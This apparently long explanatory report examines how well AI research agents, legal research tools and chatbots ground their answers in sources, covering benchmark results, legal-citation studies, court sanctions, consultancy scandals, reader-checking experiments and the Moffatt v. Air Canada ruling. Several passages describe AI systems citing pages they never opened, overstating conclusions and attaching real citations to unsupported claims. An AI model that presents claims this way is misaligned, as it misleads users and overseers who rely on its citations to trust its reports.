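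The example needed a caveat that the method suits tasks with checkable answers. A simple count of the evidence would have gone against the conclusion, 77 items to 61, but the judge is instructed not to treat the number of items as a sign of agreement. The conclusion was only that reinforcement learning would be one mainstream component, and evidence of rivals and limits does not contradict that.

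Another report's conclusion that one approach to training models on images was more promising than a rival scored 4. A cited paper did report that people preferred its results to the rival's, but a table in the same paper showed the rival scoring higher on another test. A check of that citation alone could easily have found support and passed it.

The table shows results for seven systems on 65 questions about AI research. A score of 3 or more means that a conclusion is materially overstated. DR Tulu is the small agent that Shao and colleagues trained with changing criteria, and QUEST is another open research agent.

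| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Not visible |

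The pattern was similar on three smaller sets of questions. The models tested here were much newer than those in the other tests, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Google's agent wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, about 39 per report compared with 9 for Luna. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but among reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference.

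GPT-5, the judge, exaggerates the gaps between systems. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system wrote each one. One of them gave Luna an average of 1.96 and Google's agent 2.71, while GPT-5 gave the same conclusions averages of 1.71 and 3.04. GPT-5 comes from the same company as the two best systems, which is a reason for caution. But judge models from Google and Anthropic also ranked Luna best and Google's agent worst of the three systems in that sample.

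Individual verdicts are less certain than the averages. When the judge found a material overstatement, the same researcher agreed only 62% of the time. The two researchers gave identical scores to 58% of the conclusions, though they were within one point on 96%.

### Citing pages without opening them

Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of them. It worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. Yu and colleagues call this habit "surface-level skimming" and list it among the faults of search agents. A snippet is likely to contain a study's main finding, but much less likely to include the conditions under which that finding holds.

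The figures for Claude are less clear. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count only full-page fetches and could not tell how much text the model had seen. Opening pages is also not enough by itself. QUEST visited 74% of its sources, but a second model read each page and returned only the parts relevant to what QUEST was looking for, so evidence against a conclusion could easily get lost.

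Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether reading the sources would help. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each had cited and had them write the reports again. In some runs they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, and avoid conclusive language unless the evidence justified it.

Neither change did much for Luna on its own. Its share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 26% with the instructions and to 23% with the documents, but to 12% with both. Sonnet 5's share fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions, 51% with the documents and 25% with both. The instructions to be careful helped more when the model also had the documents, which showed where care was needed. The new reports were longer than the originals, so the models had not improved their scores by saying less.

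As in FACTS Grounding, the judge considers only the documents it is given. If an agent cites three favourable studies and never finds the ten unfavourable ones, its conclusion can still get a perfect score of 1.

A person could make the same comparison by hand, but the reading alone would take hours. The documents behind a typical report from Google's agent ran to about 255,000 words, which would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. For Luna the figure was 78,000 words, or about five hours. A shop owner who asked for a report on refund periods to save time is unlikely to spend two working days checking whether its main conclusion is too strong.

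## Legal research tools and false references in professional work

A shop owner may decide that checking a research report isn't worth two working days, but a lawyer has to check it. Professional rules in most US states require lawyers to work competently and to supervise whoever helps them, and Magesh and colleagues apply both duties to AI tools. Lawyers can also search large collections of verified sources, mainly from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. If advice from a weakly grounded tool is safe wherever a person checks it, it should be safe in legal work.

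### The Stanford test of commercial tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put 202 questions to three commercial tools built on retrieval. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam materials. Another 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

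Graders with legal training labeled every answer by hand. They labeled an answer accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority, incomplete if it declined the question or gave no source, and hallucinated if it contained something false or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, relabeled 48 answers and agreed with the first label on 85% of them.

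| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often gave incomplete answers, and this largely kept its hallucination rate down. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's answers were long, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

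These rates are from 2024, and the vendors have changed their products since. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They did not try to estimate how often lawyers would encounter errors in everyday use.

### Why a real case may not support the claim

The holding, the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide, is the part of a judgment that carries authority. A judgment also recounts the facts, both sides' arguments and older law, and any of these passages may match a search better than the holding. Several of the wrong answers Magesh and colleagues collected cite real cases for points the courts did not decide.

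| Tool | Answer | What the cited case says |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | A court recognised players' rights in digital content they made in the game Second Life. | The court was describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. |
| Westlaw | When a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as returning part of the money. | The US Supreme Court held the opposite. |
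| Lexis+ AI | Missouri makes unauthorised camping on state land a crime. | The Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down in this very case. |
| Lexis+ AI | Police may search a car for a driver's documents without a warrant, under a case called *Arturo D.* | The cited case overruled *Arturo D.* |

Whether a legal answer is correct depends on the date as much as on the court. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law could stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal court region that includes Texas. This was wrong because the region's appeals court had found such a ban unconstitutional, as the article the tool cited reported. The same answer would have been right after June 2024, when the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

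A rule can also be current and come from the right place, yet not apply to the person asking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say yes and cite the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

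Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want graders to record whether each source's text matches the claim, along with the source's jurisdiction, date, stage of the case and legal standing. A dissenting judge, for example, may clearly state a rule that the majority rejected.

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's wrong answers with the documents it had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool mostly needed better reasoning about the documents it retrieved.

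Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any that Westlaw's own system flags as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing overruled cases removed the citation but kept the point, and readers lost their best clue that something was wrong.

### How the vendors replied

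The first version of the Stanford study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawSites (2024) reported criticism of the study's methods and fairness. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for researching cases and statutes, and gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. That product answered more than twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

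In a second reply, Thomson Reuters said AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a third had settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely or never ask. Both figures could be right for the questions tested, but outsiders can't check the company's. Thomson Reuters added that its home page warns of inaccuracies and that users can typically spot them quickly from the listed references. Inaccuracies are harder to spot when the answer leaves out the overruled case behind a statement.

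LexisNexis replied that it promises linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection". In practice, the promise means each link leads to a real legal document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

### Newer independent tests

Later tests have had mixed results. *VLAIR*, published by Vals AI in October 2025, used 200 research questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal tools on accuracy, at 80%, but scored six points lower for the quality of its sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions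 that involved more than one jurisdiction.

The result is encouraging, but it provides no new figures for Lexis or Westlaw. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The questions also specified which body of law to search, which removed part of the retrieval problem. The lawyers may have lost marks for writing short answers that omitted some of the expected points.

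In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two market leaders on a narrower task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. One example is whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

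The two tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. On the food stamp question, it repeatedly cited laws about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%.

The answer key came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling it. Afane and colleagues checked 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a law that did not exist, and in 135 of them the law was real and the attorneys had missed it. Correcting these raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores as fully. About one in ten of a sample of Westlaw's apparent false findings turned out to be right, which would add only about four points to its score if the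 sample is typical. Westlaw's tool also limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

A search may also fail to find the right case, and the tool should then report that. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 excerpts from US judgments, each citing a case whose holding had been blanked out. Models had to choose the missing holding from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six language models, mostly small and cheap, picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

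Demir then added a second model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when both models agreed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best language model, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. It also raised the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%. That would be a good trade for a lawyer, who loses a few minutes on an unnecessary check but may face a penalty for a wrong citation.

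### What reaches the courts

The best-known count of false material in court comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who has kept a public database since April 2023. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year, or more than four a day. In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented. The database leaves out false citations that did not come from AI, and it leaves out mere allegations except for some decisions in which judges themselves may have used AI. Because it is crowd-sourced, its coverage depends partly on who sends in cases. In June, 1,116 of about 1,600 cases came from the US, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn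 AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Most of the filers had used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents in *Who Checks the Citations?* About a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI has released much stronger models since. These rates don't count real cases cited for the wrong point.

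The Straits Times adds that the database suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. That may be true, but the database can't establish it without a count of the filings prepared with each kind of tool. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which Demir cites, the author of several filings admitted taking legal claims from a specialised Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The database also cannot give an error rate for AI-assisted legal work as a whole, because nobody counts the sound filings or the errors that lawyers caught in time. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, for example, a law clerk found made-up quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. If the lawyer had corrected the draft properly, there would be no public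 record of the clerk's discovery.

### Penalties and the duty to verify

The Louisiana judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. Other courts have imposed much harsher penalties. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had run the brief through AI review three times but had never checked the citations personally, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). After the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer sent a reply containing another false citation, then a further brief containing one more.

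In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Failla faulted the lawyer for citing cases without reading them, which would have broken the rules even if she had believed the lawyer's whole account. She relied on *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 appeals court decision that requires lawyers to read and confirm the authorities they cite. She did not object to using AI for research and writing.

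The AI had only given advice. Its output became an act with legal effect when the lawyer chose to file it, and the client lost the case.

The three rounds of AI review were a poor substitute for reading. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checking on 1,300 passages, many with planted errors. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of wrong page references. Its scores imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

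Review by colleagues can also miss false citations. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 after the partner used ChatGPT for part of a brief. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, other partners had reviewed the brief before filing, but lead counsel did not regard checking the cases as part of that review. Each reviewer could therefore assume that someone else had read the cases. Lead counsel told the court that only one of the 58 cited cases was false, but the opposing lawyers then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the firm's point.

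Courts may disregard such misgrounded citations, which are harder to prove than invented ones, when they set a penalty. In April 2026, a New York magistrate judge fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 for invented citations in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. The ruling, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), counted only completely invented citations. It did not count real cases on the right topic whose holdings the brief had entirely misstated, though it called such citations "grossly misleading".

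### False references in consultants' reports

Consultants also sell expert advice, but no opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every reference they cite. In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report on its welfare system, written by the consulting firm Deloitte at a cost of about $290,000. A researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent academic papers, and it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, Paoli (2025) reported. According to the accountancy journal AB magazine, the firm acknowledged the errors and supplied an amended version, as it did after a similar incident in Canada.

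In June 2026, a KPMG report on how businesses use AI agents came to light as containing false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found the errors. The Financial Times verified them, and all four organisations disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. KPMG removed the report from its website and opened an internal investigation, Enterprise DNA reports.

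GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Of the other 40, 28 pointed to real sources but had reworded titles or some invented details, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* therefore overstates the problem by describing all 40 titles as fake. A determined reader could probably have traced many of the 28. The false case studies were more serious, because they misled readers about what named organisations had done.

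GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems will repeat errors from such reports because the firms are so credible. A research agent that accurately cited KPMG's claim about UBS would still mislead its user, as a chatbot does when it accurately cites a fake shop's page.

These reports can't show how common the problem is in consulting. Outsiders found errors in them, but nobody has counted the reports that were sound or the false references that staff removed before publication. GPTZero also benefits commercially when it finds AI errors. Even so, KPMG's report had been public for about eight months before GPTZero exposed its errors, so readers could not treat the firm's reputation as evidence that anyone had checked the references.

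## Experiments on whether readers check the sources

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, but many of those in Charlotin's database did not. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such duty, only a reminder to double-check, like the one in GOV.UK Chat. An advisory role is safer than a transactional one only if someone catches the errors. Several experiments have measured how often people look at sources and how well they spot mistakes when they do.

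### What links do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment in spring 2024 with 4,927 people who roughly matched the US adult population. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI search, to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

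Li and Aral showed one group answers in plain text and another group, of 785 people, the same text with clickable reference links. The links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are small but statistically significant.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also compared answers whose links were all valid with answers in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. The bad links lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is within the margin of error. For broken links, the true effect is unlikely to be much larger than 0.05 points. The result for irrelevant links is much less certain, because only two questions used them.

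People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, and the extra time came mostly on the first three answers. Yet they trusted a first answer with a bad link about as much as one with good links. Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, so their figures don't show how many people opened a source.

In most of these answers, a bad link did not make the text less true, but the text of one answer was itself wrong. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system listed raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links significantly raised trust in this answer too, although readers could have spotted the mistake from the source's title.

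In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came from ChatGPT and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it.

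People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Random citations increased trust less than relevant ones, but people could tell the two apart only by looking at the addresses. The gap must therefore come from the people who looked, including any who found a bad citation and then distrusted later answers, or from differences between the groups.

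Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. "Checking" here means only moving the mouse over the citation number, so the share of answers for which someone read the source must be lower.

Checked answers also received lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, though what people found when they checked could also have lowered their trust. Few people checked citations by looking at the address, but those who checked random ones trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations.

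### How often people open a source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records to study what 900 US adults did online in March 2025, outside an experiment. Pew Research Center first reported the data in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The adults made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of them produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results.

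| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The last two differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The study can't show that the summaries caused the differences, because it didn't randomly assign people to see one.

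The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Chapekis and colleagues collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed, and recorded only the first three sources in each summary. But even a large correction would leave clicks on cited sources rare. The figure also covers all kinds of searches, including many where a mistake would hardly matter.

People check a little more when accuracy is their task. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students used nine chatbots and had to judge whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, but the students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The sample is tiny, but ordinary users may check even less, since nobody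 has told them to evaluate the answers.

Chatbot answers sometimes mention a source without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. About 32% of the answers analysed attributed information to a source, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Saved conversations may lack links that appeared on screen, so the real gap could be smaller.

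People report checking more often in surveys than the browsing data suggests. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers and 14 said they always did, while the remaining 95% or so fell in between. The survey and the browsing data could both be right, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they sometimes check. People can also verify an answer without opening its sources, and looking for more information online was one of the most common methods.

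### Designs meant to make checking easier

A confidence label takes less effort to read than a source. Warren and colleagues tested such labels on 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

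On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among people who saw some sign of confidence, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, regardless of whether the answers were right. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as actual accuracy did, so a label can help only if the system's confidence is well founded. Some groups also saw icons for sources, but nobody could open them because the answers were screenshots.

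Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting, with green for supported statements and orange for doubtful ones. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. Marking doubtful statements made people more wary, but there was no sign that it made them investigate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also found that rewording a model's justifications, or matching their tone to its confidence, did not help raters detect errors. More capable models made fewer mistakes, but their justifications for wrong answers were no easier to recognise as unsound.

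Showing people the evidence works better. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows where on a web page the evidence for an answer appears. With it, people correctly judged 70% of wrong answers, compared with 60% without it, and took almost the same time. For right answers, the share rose from 71% to 86%, and the average time fell from 82 seconds to 71.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three ways to help people judge an AI's answers. The 162 participants reviewed answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One, for example, placed a Scottish study in Canada. A third of the participants could consult the full article, a third saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a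 third saw another AI's explanation.

| Help available | Seconds per judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that readers caught is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the passages, this is (0.831 − 0.647 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 81%.

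The passages saved more than a quarter of the time without reducing the share of errors caught, though they made people reject more right answers. The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them missed more than half of the errors. Even so, overall accuracy was only slightly lower with explanations (81%) than with the full article (86%). When most answers are right, someone who accepts nearly all of them scores well, as the most lenient judge model in FACTS Grounding did.

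The experiment put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. The AI sometimes objected anyway. An AI that argued for and against each answer might do less damage.

A chatbot's users may also do worse with passages than these participants did. Irons and colleagues excluded work by people who had not opened the material, so the 81% applies only to people who open it. The planted errors were also false statements that readers could check against the article. Three passages would be less useful for noticing that an answer had left out an exception, because the exception might be elsewhere in the article. On answers that combined several points, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over those with passages could be due to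 chance.

### Errors caught and errors acted on

The protection that checking provides depends on two numbers. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and readers catch a share *d* of the errors, then the share of answers that are wrong and still acted on is

e × (1 − d)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong. All values are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people act on every answer they do not reject.

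| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Errors caught | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 |

An agent that made the same 1,000 decisions itself, with the same error rate and no review, would also act on 100 errors, so unchecked advice leads to as many mistakes as unreviewed action. Advice can even lead to more mistakes if the advising agent is less accurate. Over 1,000 decisions, an agent that acts alone and is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 mistakes, while one that is wrong 10% of the time and advises people who catch 30% of its errors leads to 70.

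The share of errors people catch is the share of wrong answers they check multiplied by the share of errors they find when they check. Suppose people check 10% of wrong answers, close to the overall rate that Ding and colleagues measured, and catch 81% of the errors they check, as people given passages did in the CSIRO experiment. They would then catch about 8 of every 100 errors and act on the other 92.

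This estimate is rough because it combines two very different experiments. People may check wrong answers more often than right ones, because some wrong answers look suspicious. If they checked half of the wrong answers, they would catch about 40% of the errors. They may also recognise some errors without looking anything up, although the similar ratings for right and wrong answers in Warren and colleagues' experiment suggest this helps only a little.

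Displaying evidence better after readers click on a source helps them catch more of the errors in the answers they check, but it doesn't increase the share of answers they check. If readers checked 10 of 100 wrong answers, 90 errors would remain even if they caught every error in those 10. Showing a quotation inside the answer could also increase the share they check, because they would see it without having to click.

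### Checking only when it matters

Readers may be right not to check most answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and checking catches 81% of the errors, each check prevents a mistake about 8% of the time. At 33 seconds a check, preventing one mistake takes nearly seven minutes (33 ÷ 0.081 seconds). Checking is a waste of time if a wrong answer would do less harm than losing those seven minutes, as is the case for most questions about films or football. On this view, low click rates are harmless as long as people check before high-stakes decisions.

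In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of users said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. In the experiment, people also rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on gardening or mathematics. But in the groups that saw a sign of confidence, people were not significantly better at recognising which answers were wrong in medicine than in the other subjects.

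Two sets of experiments varied the stakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some people could get advice from an AI, which the researchers had set up to give wrong answers. In one experiment with 812 people, half won $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

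| | Right answers, nothing at stake | Right answers, money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 28% | 33% |
| Wrong AI advice available | 10% | 17% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and gave more right answers. They still did much worse than people who had no AI to ask. In a later experiment, people saw a reminder of the stakes before every question. The share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8% among people with access to the advice, and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Ten cents is a very low stake, however, and a larger one might have a stronger effect.

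In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer over each decision but followed wrong AI advice more often. The 52 participants looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group had a £4.50 bonus at risk and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other had £1.50 at risk and read that it was mild. The sample was small, and both groups rated the diagnosis as equally important, so the difference in stakes may not have felt very large.

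None of these studies tests whether people open sources more often when the stakes are high. Neither set of experiments gave people a source to open, and the browsing data do not record the stakes of each search. To test this directly, researchers would need to plant errors in cited answers, vary the stakes, and record which sources people opened.

To check sources only when the stakes are high, people also have to know when that is. GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about giving a house to a sister would have made the gift look free of capital gains tax, so readers would have seen little reason to check the answer.

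## Moffatt v. Air Canada: liability for a chatbot's wrong answer

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody checks its source, either the customer or the operator bears the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in the Canadian province of British Columbia put that loss on the operator, ordering the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's answer about a discount (Rivers, 2024). The chatbot had only given information, and the passenger had made the bookings.

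### The answer and the page it linked to

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued.

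The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to an Air Canada page titled "Bereavement travel". The policy on that page did not allow customers to claim the discount after they had travelled. The answer was therefore misgrounded, because its link led to a relevant page that contradicted it.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the representative explained whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, for $794.98 out and $845.38 back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page.

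### Why Air Canada had to pay

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
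3. **Negligence.** A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. Rivers found that Air Canada had not done so.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

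The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers did not expect a passenger to check sources the way courts expect lawyers to read the cases they cite.

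The chatbot's answer linked to a page on Air Canada's own website that stated the correct rule, but the link did not protect the airline from liability.

Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms, but failed because the airline described the terms without supplying a copy. A company that supplied a copy might have more success with this defence.

Rivers awarded damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the chatbot's misleading answer, rather than ordering the airline to honor that answer. Rivers calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, and awarded $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The award was $20 too low because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each. The tickets cost $1,640.36 and would have cost $969.48 at the bereavement rate,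 a difference of $670.88.

This way of measuring damages could defeat some other claims. Suppose the invented shop's chatbot tells two customers that they have 60 days to return a coat, when the limit is 30, and both come back on day 45. The first would have returned the coat in time if the chatbot had given the right limit, so the wrong answer caused the loss of the refund. The second liked the coat until day 40 and would have missed the real deadline anyway. The wrong answer may not have caused the second customer any loss, unless the longer period persuaded them to buy the coat.

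### What a small claim can establish

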